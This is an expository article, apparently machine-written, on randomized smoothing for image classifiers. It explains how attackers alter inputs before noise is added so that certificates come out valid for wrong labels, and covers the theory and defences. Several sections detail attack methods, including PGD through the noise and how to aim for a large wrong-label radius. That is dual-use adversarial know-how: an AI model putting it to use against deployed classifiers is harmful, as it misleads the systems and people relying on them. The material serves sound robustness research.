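# Pre-perturbation attacks on randomized smoothing: valid certificates for wrong labels

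## What randomized smoothing guarantees

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier resistant to small malicious changes in its inputs, and for proving how large a change it can resist. To label an image, the defender makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each copy, runs an ordinary neural network (the base classifier) on all of them, and returns the most common label. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier. If the most common label has a clear enough majority, a theorem from 2019 guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a computed distance of the original. This guarantee is called a certificate, and the distance is its certified radius.

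A pre-perturbation attack alters the image before the defender adds the noise. The defender then computes a certificate around the altered image, and that certificate can be mathematically valid even if the label is wrong.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model mislabels it. Two research groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks in 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025).

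Saying that an image has changed "slightly" requires a way to measure the change. An image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a change to it is another list of the same length. The l2 norm of the change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The two can differ greatly. Networks usually take photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. If those 150,528 values are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and each is shifted by one brightness step out of 255, the change has an l-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an l2 norm of about 1.5. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that an l2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change a single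 pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8.

Most of the attacks in this field assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. That is generous to the attacker on purpose, since the aim is to test a defence against the worst case. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as one rule, which the attacker applies over and over:

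x_next = Π( x_now + s · sign(∇L) )

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right label. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step of size s in that direction, and the projection Π then moves the result back into the allowed region, for instance all images within a fixed l-infinity distance of the clean input. A version for l2 limits works the same way with a different step and projection.

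Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD around 100,000 times from random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but a model that resists PGD may still fail against other attacks. Published defences have a poor record, and NIST describes a single study that circumvented 13 of them. Certificates are meant to solve this problem by proving that no perturbation within a given distance can change the label, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

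### The smoothed classifier

Write f for the base classifier and g for the smoothed one. For an input x,

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε is isotropic Gaussian, meaning it is drawn independently for every pixel value with the same standard deviation σ. The defender picks σ in advance and uses it for all inputs. The noise is much larger than the changes it is supposed to defend against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet image typically has an l2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are mostly below 2.

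A network trained only on clean photographs tends to fail on images this grainy, so defenders normally train the base classifier on noisy images too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that without noisy training images, certified results degrade sharply on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it doesn't always yield a useful radius.

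### The radius theorem

Earlier researchers had already proved that smoothing with Gaussian noise gives some protection, but their radii were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen and colleagues found the exact one. Suppose that, on noisy copies of x, the base classifier returns its most common label with probability at least pA, and every other label with probability at most pB, where pA is at least as large as pB. Then g returns that most common label for every input whose l2 distance from x is less than

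R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 at a probability of one half, 1.28 at 90% and 3.09 at 99.9%. So the radius grows with the noise level and with the size of the majority.

There is a simpler form that almost everyone uses in practice. The labels other than the winner share a probability of at most 1 − pA between them, so one can set pB = 1 − pA and treat the problem as a contest between two classes, the winner and everything else. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shrinks to

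R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

The short formula gives a smaller radius than the full one when the remaining votes are spread across several labels. With pA = 0.6 and no other label above 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the short one only 0.25σ. But Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining votes tend to go to a single runner-up, which makes the difference small.

The proof of the theorem considers the worst classifier consistent with what is known about f. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and an attacker who adds δ to x shifts the whole cloud by δ. We know only that f returns the winning label on at least a share pA of the original cloud. Many classifiers meet this condition, and they differ in where they assign other labels. The worst one assigns them to the points farthest in the direction of δ.

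The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that this worst case is a classifier that divides space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, returning the winning label on the near side and another label on the far side. The boundary is flat because the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original's depends only on position along δ, and increases in that direction.

For a half-space like this the calculation is short. The near side holds a share pA of the original cloud, so the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the shift, the near side holds a share

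Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm of the change. That share stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, which happens when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Any real base classifier does at least as well as the worst one, so its majority survives every shorter change. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, for example, the boundary is 0.64 away, and a change of length 0.3 can cut the winner's share from 90% to 75% at the very worst.

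Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone. For any perturbation larger than this radius, some base classifier with the same pA and pB has a smoothed label that changes. Knowing more about the network might justify a larger radius. They construct a case in which g returns the same label everywhere but the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists nearby.

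The true label of x appears nowhere in this argument. The winning label is whichever one the base classifier returns most often around x.

### Certifying one image

For a neural network nobody can compute pA exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with their usual settings, goes like this:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
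2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true probability, using a method that overshoots the truth with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If it is one half or less, abstain.

Steps 1 and 2 use separate samples because the label that wins a sample looks slightly more probable in that sample than it really is. Estimating its probability from fresh copies removes this bias. If the small sample picks the wrong candidate, the large one will usually put its probability below half, and the classifier will abstain. Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Lin and colleagues write as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1 for a count of k out of n.

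For example, with σ = 0.5, suppose the base classifier labels 91 of the first 100 noisy copies of a cat image "tabby cat", which becomes the candidate label. It then gives 90,000 of the next 100,000 copies the same label, a share of 0.900 with a lower confidence bound of about 0.897. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63. If the candidate had received only 50,300 of the 100,000 votes, the bound would have been about 0.498 and the smoothed classifier would have abstained, despite a majority in the sample. Any certificate requires at least roughly 50,500 votes.

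An attacker can make the smoothed classifier abstain by nudging an image to a point where two labels nearly tie. Abstention is less of a problem on ordinary images. Cohen and colleagues also give a routine that takes less computation and returns a label without a radius. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all 100,000 copies receive the same label. This does not show that the label's true probability is 1, since a probability slightly below 1 could easily produce a unanimous vote. The best available lower bound after n unanimous votes is α^(1/n), which here is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The largest radius the procedure can ever return is therefore

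σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ

More sampling would raise the ceiling only slightly, to about 4.35σ for a million unanimous votes. Sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, and Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 images this way would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Their method trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, so certifying a new image takes one run of that network.

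The guarantee is probabilistic. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the label can change. Over 50,000 images, that allows an average of up to 50 faulty certificates.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers score smoothed classifiers by certified accuracy. At radius R, this is the share of test images that receive the correct label together with a certified radius of at least R. These are the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues for two noise levels, in per cent:

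| Radius R | Noise level σ = 0.5 | Noise level σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 38 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 26 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 19 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 15 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 12 |

The σ = 0.5 column drops suddenly to zero because of the sampling ceiling, which is about 1.9 at that noise level. Doubling the noise raises the ceiling to 3.8, but the classifier then classifies fewer images correctly to begin with.

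The researchers computed these figures by running the procedure on clean test images and counting only the certified labels that matched the dataset's. A deployed system has no correct labels to compare against, and the label and radius it outputs don't show whether the label is right.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports the share of images certified with any label and the share certified with the correct one. On ImageNet, with a standard network, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, these shares are 54.65% and 47.62%. About one certificate in eight therefore covered a label that disagrees with the dataset, even though nobody had attacked the images. With a larger model that removes the noise from each copy before labelling it, the shares are 68.44% and 51.60%, so the proportion rises to about one in four. A classifier's high certified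 accuracy on a test set does not guarantee that a given certificate covers the correct label.

According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, defenders usually certify whatever image arrives, even though it may have been attacked, and use the label if it is certified out to some preset distance r. Distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved the clean input by less than r, the clean input lies inside the certified region around the image that arrived, and the smoothed classifier gives both the same label. The theorem was designed to provide this protection, but it depends on the attacker's change being smaller than r, which the defender cannot check without the clean input.

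## A worked example: how an attacked input gets a certificate for the wrong label

The attack is easiest to follow for a base classifier with two classes and a flat boundary between them. Let f(x) = sign(w·x + b), where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a fixed number. Inputs on one side of the boundary are labeled "cat" and inputs on the other side "dog". The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

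Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves this classifier unchanged. Gaussian noise centred on an input has more than half its mass on the input's side of the boundary, so g gives every input the same label as f. They also prove that the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, since this classifier is the flat-boundary worst case from the proof of the radius theorem. At a distance d from the boundary, pA = Φ(d/σ). No larger radius would be valid, so the certificate for the wrong label is not the result of a loose bound.

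Suppose σ = 0.5 and a clean photograph of a cat lies inside the cat region, 0.6 from its boundary. Before the defender adds any noise, the attacker moves the photograph towards the boundary along the shortest route across it.

| Length of the change | Position after the change | Label | pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 inside "cat" | cat | 0.885 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 inside "cat" | cat | 0.579 | 0.1 |
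| 0.7 | 0.1 inside "dog" | dog | 0.579 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 inside "dog" | dog | 0.964 | 0.9 |

The change of 0.5 cannot flip the label because it is shorter than the clean photograph's certified radius. The change of 0.7 flips the label, but the resulting radius is so small that a cautious defender might well ignore the answer. The change of 1.5 produces the label "dog" with a radius of 0.9, which is 50% larger than the radius for the clean cat photograph. A defender who saw both outputs and trusted the larger radius would pick the wrong label.

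These are exact values. With 100,000 noisy copies, the sampling procedure would typically return a radius of about 0.59 for the clean photograph and 0.89 for the attacked one.

The defender made no mistake. The certificate for the attacked photograph guarantees that every image within 0.9 of it gets the label "dog", and every such image does. The clean cat photograph is 1.5 away, so the guarantee does not cover it. The clean photograph's own certificate was also true, but it covered only changes smaller than 0.6.

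A change of length 1.5 can be inconspicuous, since shifting a whole ImageNet photograph by one brightness step produces a change of about that length. We can't tell from the linear example whether an attacker can get a large wrong-label radius from a change this small on a real network. That has to be tested by experiment.

### Certified regions with different labels cannot overlap

In both successful attacks in the table, the length of the change equals the clean radius plus the attacked radius (0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5). For a general base classifier, the length is at least this sum.

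Let x be the clean input and x' = x + δ the attacked one, and suppose g gives them different labels. Write R(x) and R(x') for their certified radii. If ‖δ‖ were smaller than R(x) + R(x'), some point z on the straight line between the two inputs would lie within R(x) of x and also within R(x') of x'. The certificate at x would then imply g(z) = g(x), and the certificate at x' would imply g(z) = g(x'). Since g cannot give z two labels, this is impossible, and so

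‖δ‖ ≥ R(x) + R(x')

Rearranging gives R(x') ≤ ‖δ‖ − R(x). The radius for a wrong label is at most the length of the change minus the clean input's radius. For the cat photograph, an attacker limited to changes of length at most 1.0 could get a "dog" certificate with a radius of at most 0.4.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves the case of equal radii. If two inputs have different labels and each is robust out to ε, they must lie more than 2ε apart. The proof applies to classifiers in general. The argument above doesn't rely on Gaussian noise either, since it needs only two true guarantees about one classifier.

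That requirement means that both certificates must describe the same smoothed classifier, with the same base network and noise, and that both confidence bounds must hold. If the defender fits the noise to each input, the certificates at x and x' describe two different classifiers, and z can get a different label from each without contradiction. Each confidence bound fails with a probability of at most 0.1%, so both hold at least 99.8% of the time. An attacker who submits the same image repeatedly gets a fresh draw of noise each time and will eventually get a faulty bound, but with 100,000 noisy copies per submission, a faulty bound is usually only slightly too high.

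An attack must satisfy the inequality, but satisfying it does not guarantee success. The linear classifier is the attacker's best case. On a real network, the label may stay the same far beyond the certified radius, and the boundary may curve so that the attacker cannot get 0.9 deep into the wrong region with a change of 1.5.

In practice, a defender also learns little from the inequality, because they don't know R(x) or δ when the attacked input arrives. If the radius is 0.9, they can conclude only that any change that flipped the label was at least 0.9 long.

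### The difference from ordinary evasion

Security researchers use the term evasion attack for any change to an input that is made while the model is in use and causes a wrong output. In an evasion attack on a smoothed classifier, the attacker submits an altered input, and the defender then draws fresh noise. Evasion and pre-perturbation attacks therefore both happen before the noise, although the name "pre-perturbation attack" may suggest that they differ in timing.

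*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack on a smoothed classifier g as an input within a set distance of x that g labels differently from x. The changes of 0.7 and 1.5 both produce such an input if the set distance is large enough. The noise affects the definition only through g.

Certified accuracy is measured with certificates centred on clean test images. In a pre-perturbation attack, the certificate is centred on the altered image, which is the only one the defender has. The attacker wants a wrong label with a radius large enough for the defender to rely on. The change of 0.7 produces a wrong label, which is enough for an evasion attack, but the radius is too small for a good pre-perturbation attack.

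Dimitrov and colleagues also define a measure that fits this second goal. The strength of an attack is the radius that the standard certification procedure returns for the wrong label around the attacked input. In the linear example, the change of 0.7 has a strength of 0.1, and the change of 1.5 has a strength of 0.9.

They used this measure to test a way to construct attacks. First they ran PGD on the base network to collect many adversarial versions of one image, and fitted a box around them. Then they shrank the box step by step until a verification program could prove that the base network gave the wrong label to every point inside. They used the middle of the box as the attacked input, moving it back within the permitted distance of the clean image if necessary. On five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, these inputs had wrong-label radii on average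 about two to six times as large as those of the individual PGD attacks inside the boxes.

Dimitrov and colleagues conjecture that the middle of the box does better because adversarial examples are denser around it. That is plausible, since g takes a vote over a cloud of points around the input, and the wrong label wins by more when more of those points are misclassified. An input just across the boundary has nearly as many right labels as wrong ones in its cloud. The PGD attacks in this comparison targeted the base network rather than the smoothed classifier, so stronger attacks were possible. Still, the result shows that among attacks that all count as evasion, some can obtain certificates several times larger than others.

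### Stable labels and correct labels

Smoothed classifiers also certify wrong labels for images that nobody has attacked, as Zargarbashi and colleagues found, and more sampling does not cure this. Cohen and colleagues checked the labels from their cheaper routine, the one that returns no radius, in two separate ways. They called a label "correct" if it matched the dataset, and "accurate" if it matched g, whose label they took from a much larger sample. These are their results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, in per cent of test images:

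| Noisy copies per image | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 23 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 30 | 1 |

To the nearest per cent, the routine never returned a label other than g's, so the wrong labels it returned were g's own errors. Taking a hundred times as many copies cut the abstention rate by 11 percentage points, and 7 of those points became wrong labels. g's label for those images was already wrong, and the extra copies gave the routine enough evidence to return it.

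An attacker exploits the same gap. The vote measures how much the noisy copies of an input agree, and the copies of an image deep in the wrong region agree strongly on the wrong label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate therefore does not reveal whether somebody has attacked the input.

### Rejecting inputs with a small radius

The defender can still make the attack harder by accepting an answer only if its certified radius is at least some threshold r. A wrong label then has to come with R(x') ≥ r, and putting this into the inequality gives

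‖δ‖ ≥ R(x) + r

Without the rule, a change just over 0.6 would be enough to get the cat photograph accepted as a dog. With r = 0.5, an attacker has to move the photograph by at least 1.1, so the change of 0.7 no longer works, but the change of 1.5 still does.

If the rule also accepts the clean input, then R(x) is at least r too, and the attacker needs a change of at least 2r. However, the rule rejects many clean inputs, as the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.5 show. In the table below, the second column is their certified accuracy, and the last two columns follow from it and the inequality.

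| Threshold r | Clean images accepted with the right label | Share of correctly labelled images that the rule rejects | Shortest possible successful attack on an accepted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 22% | 67% | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 88% | 3.0 |

A threshold of 1.0 already rejects two thirds of the images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. But an attacker then needs a change of length at least 2.0 to turn any of the remaining images into an accepted wrong answer. On a CIFAR-10 image, shifting every colour value by nine brightness steps produces a change of about that length.

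The last column applies only to images that the rule accepts when they are clean, and an attacker can start from a different one. Suppose a cat photograph has a certified radius of only 0.1. With r = 0.5, the rule rejects it, but a change of 0.6 could be enough to get it accepted as a dog. For images near the boundary, the protection is therefore little more than r. An image that g already mislabels with a radius of r or more has no protection, because the attacker can submit it unchanged.

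The sampling ceiling is about 1.9 at this noise level, so a threshold of 2.0 would reject every input. At σ = 0.5, the inequality can guarantee a minimum change of at most about 3.8, and only for a clean image with a unanimous vote under the strictest usable threshold. At σ = 1.0 the ceiling is twice as high, but the share of CIFAR-10 images with the right label falls from 66% to 47% before the defender rejects anything. With a threshold of 1.0, both noise levels leave 22% of images correctly labeled and accepted. At 1.5 the noisier classifier leads 14% to 8%, so doubling the noise makes sense only for a defender who is willing to reject most inputs.

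### Global robustness

Leino and colleagues arrived at the same rule by a different argument. An ordinary classifier cannot be robust at every input, because some inputs always lie right next to a boundary. They therefore add an output, ⊥, which means the classifier declines to answer. They call a classifier ε-globally robust if no two inputs within distance ε of each other get different labels, not counting ⊥. Such a classifier always declines in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes.

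They point out that, in operation, this is the same as answering only when the classifier can certify the input out to ε/2. So a smoothed classifier that rejects every input whose certified radius is below r is 2r-globally robust, up to its small probability of a faulty certificate. Like the radius theorem, the definition does not involve true labels, so a classifier that returned "dog" for every input would satisfy it.

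Their own networks, called GloRo Nets, build the rule into the model and use no noise. For each class i they compute a number K_i, an upper bound on how much the network's output for that class can change per unit of change in the input. (Such a bound is called a Lipschitz bound.) If class j has the highest output, the network gives ⊥ the score

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all other classes i

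and declines to answer if y_⊥ is higher than y_j. Suppose "cat" scores 3.0, "dog" scores 1.0 and both bounds are 4. A change of length 0.2 can close the gap between them by at most 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so y_⊥ is 2.6 and the network answers "cat". For a length of 0.3, y_⊥ is 3.4 and the network declines.

The main attraction of GloRo Nets is speed. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took a GloRo Net 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing with the same network architecture took more than ten hours. But Leino and colleagues report that at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, smoothing correctly labeled and certified 64.2% of images, compared with 58.4% for the GloRo Net. The GloRo guarantee is deterministic in principle, but it depends on K_i being a true upper bound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the method Leino and colleagues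 use to compute these bounds is not guaranteed to be sound, and replaces it with one whose correctness a computer can check.

### Detecting attacks and classifying them

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, rejecting an attacked input is easier than labelling it correctly by only a factor of two in distance.

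In this result, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around a clean input if it labels that input correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. A robust classifier must correctly label every version within its distance. Tramèr shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be converted into a detector robust at ε, and that a detector robust at ε can be converted into a classifier robust at ε/2.

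A detector built from a classifier searches for any point within ε/2 of the incoming input that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. If this detector accepted an attacked input with a wrong label, the classifier would have to give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of the attacked input, including the point halfway back to the clean input. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of the clean input, so the classifier would not be robust within ε/2 of the clean input. This is the non-overlap argument again, with both radii equal to ε/2.

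For the opposite direction, suppose an attacked input lies within ε/2 of a clean one and the detector rejects it. We can search within ε/2 of the attacked input for any point that the detector accepts, and use that point's label. The search always succeeds because the clean input is in range. Any accepted point it finds is within ε of the clean input, so its label is right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

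Both searches are infeasible to run exactly on a large neural network. We can replace the first with a certificate by accepting an input only if the classifier can certify its label out to ε/2. This is the rejection rule with r = ε/2, except that it also rejects some robust inputs that the classifier can't certify. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) had already used a different kind of certificate this way. Its method flags every adversarial example within its size limit, but it also flags some clean inputs.

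The conversion from classifier to detector also explains the losses in the CIFAR-10 table. The detector's accuracy on clean inputs equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. A detector built from a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 to catch changes of length up to 1.0 therefore labels only 43% of clean images correctly. Converting a detector into a classifier causes no such loss.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims of 14 detectors that came without certificates. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against l2 changes of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, when the best existing one had 30%. Most of the claims were based on tests against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and later researchers broke many of these defences. Certified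 methods showed no such discrepancy. A certified classifier with 39% accuracy against l-infinity changes of 4/255 implies a detector with 39% at 8/255, and the best certified detector reached 37%. Tramèr cautions that the theorem means less for certified methods, because unlimited computing time would probably produce better certificates. But the match suggests that a detector that catches attacks well beyond twice the certified radius would imply a much better classifier than the current ones.

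More recent work has tried to make certified detection cheap enough for everyday use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from a version of the non-overlap inequality in terms of the network's outputs. Write q for the margin, the gap between the highest output and the second highest, and L for a Lipschitz bound on the whole network. Then a successful attack must satisfy

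q(x') ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖ − q(x)

Dividing each margin by √2·L gives the radius that the Lipschitz bound certifies, which yields the earlier inequality. Their detector is supposed to catch every label-changing attack of length up to ε, whichever clean input it started from. This is stricter than global robustness because it includes clean inputs at the very edge of their class, where R(x) is almost zero. A rejection rule needs a threshold of ε, rather than ε/2, to meet this requirement.

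The clean margin q(x) is unknown when an input arrives, and useful values of L are hard to obtain for ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues estimate both from points near the input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack they tried within the limit, and the formal guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks. But the detectors again rejected many clean inputs too. For changes of length up to 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the network on adversarial examples beforehand lowered this to 32.2%, and the detector still rejected at least 99% of the attacks.

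## The 2019 attacks on smoothed classifiers and training against them

In 2019 two research groups attacked smoothed classifiers directly. Both sought a wrong label and ignored the certified radius that came with it, so these were ordinary evasion attacks. Stronger classifiers and more ambitious attacks have since superseded the results. But the second group found a way to account for the smoothing noise when constructing an attack, and later work still uses its training method as a baseline.

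### Searching beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues tested how far beyond the certified radius R the label survives. For a linear classifier it can change just beyond R, but neural networks are not linear. They used an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and searched for a change that would flip the label of each image it had labelled correctly with a radius R. The search succeeded for 17% of images when changes could be up to 1.5R long, and for 53% at 2R.

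At twice the certified radius, Cohen and colleagues still found no successful attack for 47% of the images. The true boundary may lie further away for those images, or the search may have missed it. The second explanation is plausible given how the attack worked. At each of 20 steps, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, computed the gradient of the loss for each one, and moved the image by 0.1 in the direction of the average. They admit that an attacker needs a wrong label to overtake the right one in the vote, not a higher average loss, and they left effective attacks to others. The 17% and 53% are therefore lower limits on the share of these images an attacker could flip.

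### Attacking through the noise

The simplest attack ignores the noise and runs PGD on the base classifier f, looking for a changed image that f mislabels. However, the smoothed classifier runs f on noisy copies of that image and practically never on the image itself. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 28 away from the original in l2 distance, while the attacker's change is usually smaller than 2. The base classifier can easily mislabel the changed image and still label most of its noisy copies correctly.

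Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attack the cloud instead. The vote itself has no useful gradient, because a tiny shift in the pixels usually leaves every copy's label as it was. They therefore work with the probabilities that the network computes before it picks a label. Write F(x)_y for the probability that the base network gives the right label y. The attacker draws m noise samples ε₁ to ε_m and computes the loss of the averaged prediction:

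J(x') = −log( (1/m) · Σ F(x' + εᵢ)_y )

The gradient of J with respect to x' is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that a random sample stands in for an average over all possible noise. Each step is then ordinary PGD for an l2 limit:

x_next = Π( x_now + s · ∇J / ‖∇J‖ )

The step size s is twice the limit divided by the number of steps, so the steps add up to twice the limit. The attack can therefore reach the edge of the permitted region and then move along it.

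Cohen and colleagues had averaged in a different place. They took the loss −log F(x' + εᵢ)_y of each copy separately and averaged the losses. The two formulas look almost the same, but they can disagree about which change is better. Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies, and the attacker compares two possible changes:

| | Probability of the right label on each copy | Votes for the right label | Loss of the averaged prediction | Average of the separate losses |
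|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Change B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 2 of 3 | 0.51 | 2.37 |

Only change A turns the vote in the attacker's favor. Maximizing the average of the separate losses leads the attacker to B, because one wrong copy with a very high loss outweighs two that are still right. Maximizing the loss of the averaged prediction leads the attacker to A.

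The gradients show the same thing. If pᵢ is the right label's probability on copy i and gᵢ is the gradient of that copy's own loss, then

∇J = Σ pᵢgᵢ / Σ pᵢ

This is a weighted average of the separate gradients. Copies that the network already mislabels have a pᵢ close to zero and contribute little, so the average comes mostly from copies that the network still labels correctly. Cohen and colleagues gave every copy the same weight. With a single copy (m = 1), the two methods are identical.

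Salman and colleagues tested the attack with between 1 and 128 noisy copies per step against the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. With one copy, it did worse than plain PGD on the base classifier, so the gradient at one random copy is a poorer guide than the gradient at the image without added noise. The attack grew stronger with more copies, but showed no noticeable improvement beyond 128. With 128 copies and 20 steps, it requires 2,560 gradient computations per image.

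They also derived a version of the attack that needs no gradients from the network. It multiplies the noise in each noisy copy of the input by the network's output for that copy, then averages the results. This works even if the attacker sees only labels. In practice it was quite weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from one sample to the next.

Whether averaging is worth the extra computation depends on the noise level. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, aiming for a particular wrong label and counting every gradient computation. At σ = 0.25, PGD with one noisy copy per step did well if it ran for long enough, since successive steps already average over the noise to some extent. At σ = 0.5, 100 steps with ten copies each succeeded on 40.3% of images,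 compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one copy each. They averaged the separate gradients with equal weights, so the experiment doesn't test which loss is better. They also allowed large perturbations, since an l-infinity norm of 8/255 permits an l2 norm of up to about 12 on an ImageNet image.

An attacker who wants a certificate for the wrong label would have to adapt the attack of Salman and colleagues. J increases whenever the right label loses probability, but that probability may scatter over several wrong labels, in which case the certification procedure abstains. Their experiments counted an abstention as a success for the attacker, and the classifier's accuracy under attack rose when the defender drew more noisy copies and abstained less. To get a certificate, the attacker can instead raise the average probability of one chosen wrong label. It also helps to keep going after the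 label flips, as PGD does, because an image that has only just crossed the boundary has a small certified radius. Salman and colleagues also used DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which looks for the closest mislabelled image and so is less suited to this goal.

### SmoothAdv training

Salman and colleagues mainly wanted the attack for training. Their method, SmoothAdv, changes how the base classifier learns and leaves the certification procedure alone. For each training image it works like this:

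1. Draw m noise samples.
2. Run a few steps of the attack on the image, using the same samples at every step.
3. Add those samples to the attacked image, which gives m noisy copies of it.
4. Train the base classifier to give all the copies the original image's label.

Cohen and colleagues had already trained on noisy copies of the clean image, so Salman and colleagues added only the attack. They kept the same network architectures to make the comparison fair. On CIFAR-10 they tried noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0, attack limits from 0.25 to 2.0, two to ten attack steps and one to eight noisy copies. On ImageNet they used one or two steps and a single noisy copy because training takes a lot of compute. They certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images.

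The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the best classifier for each radius:

| Radius | CIFAR-10, noisy images only | CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | ImageNet, noisy images only | ImageNet, SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 49 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 37 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| 3.0 | – | – | 12 | 20 |

These are large gains. On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers' certified accuracy, which is a guaranteed minimum, was higher than the accuracy measured for the old ones under one particular attack.

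Each row reports the best classifier for its radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole column. Salman and colleagues had many more classifiers to choose from than Cohen and colleagues did, which probably inflates SmoothAdv's advantage a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 15 points on 10,000 test images. Training against the attack also lowered accuracy on clean images. The ImageNet classifier with the best certified accuracy at a radius of about 1.5 labelled 54.6% of clean images correctly, against 57.2% for its counterpart trained without the attack. A higher attack limit in training raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones.

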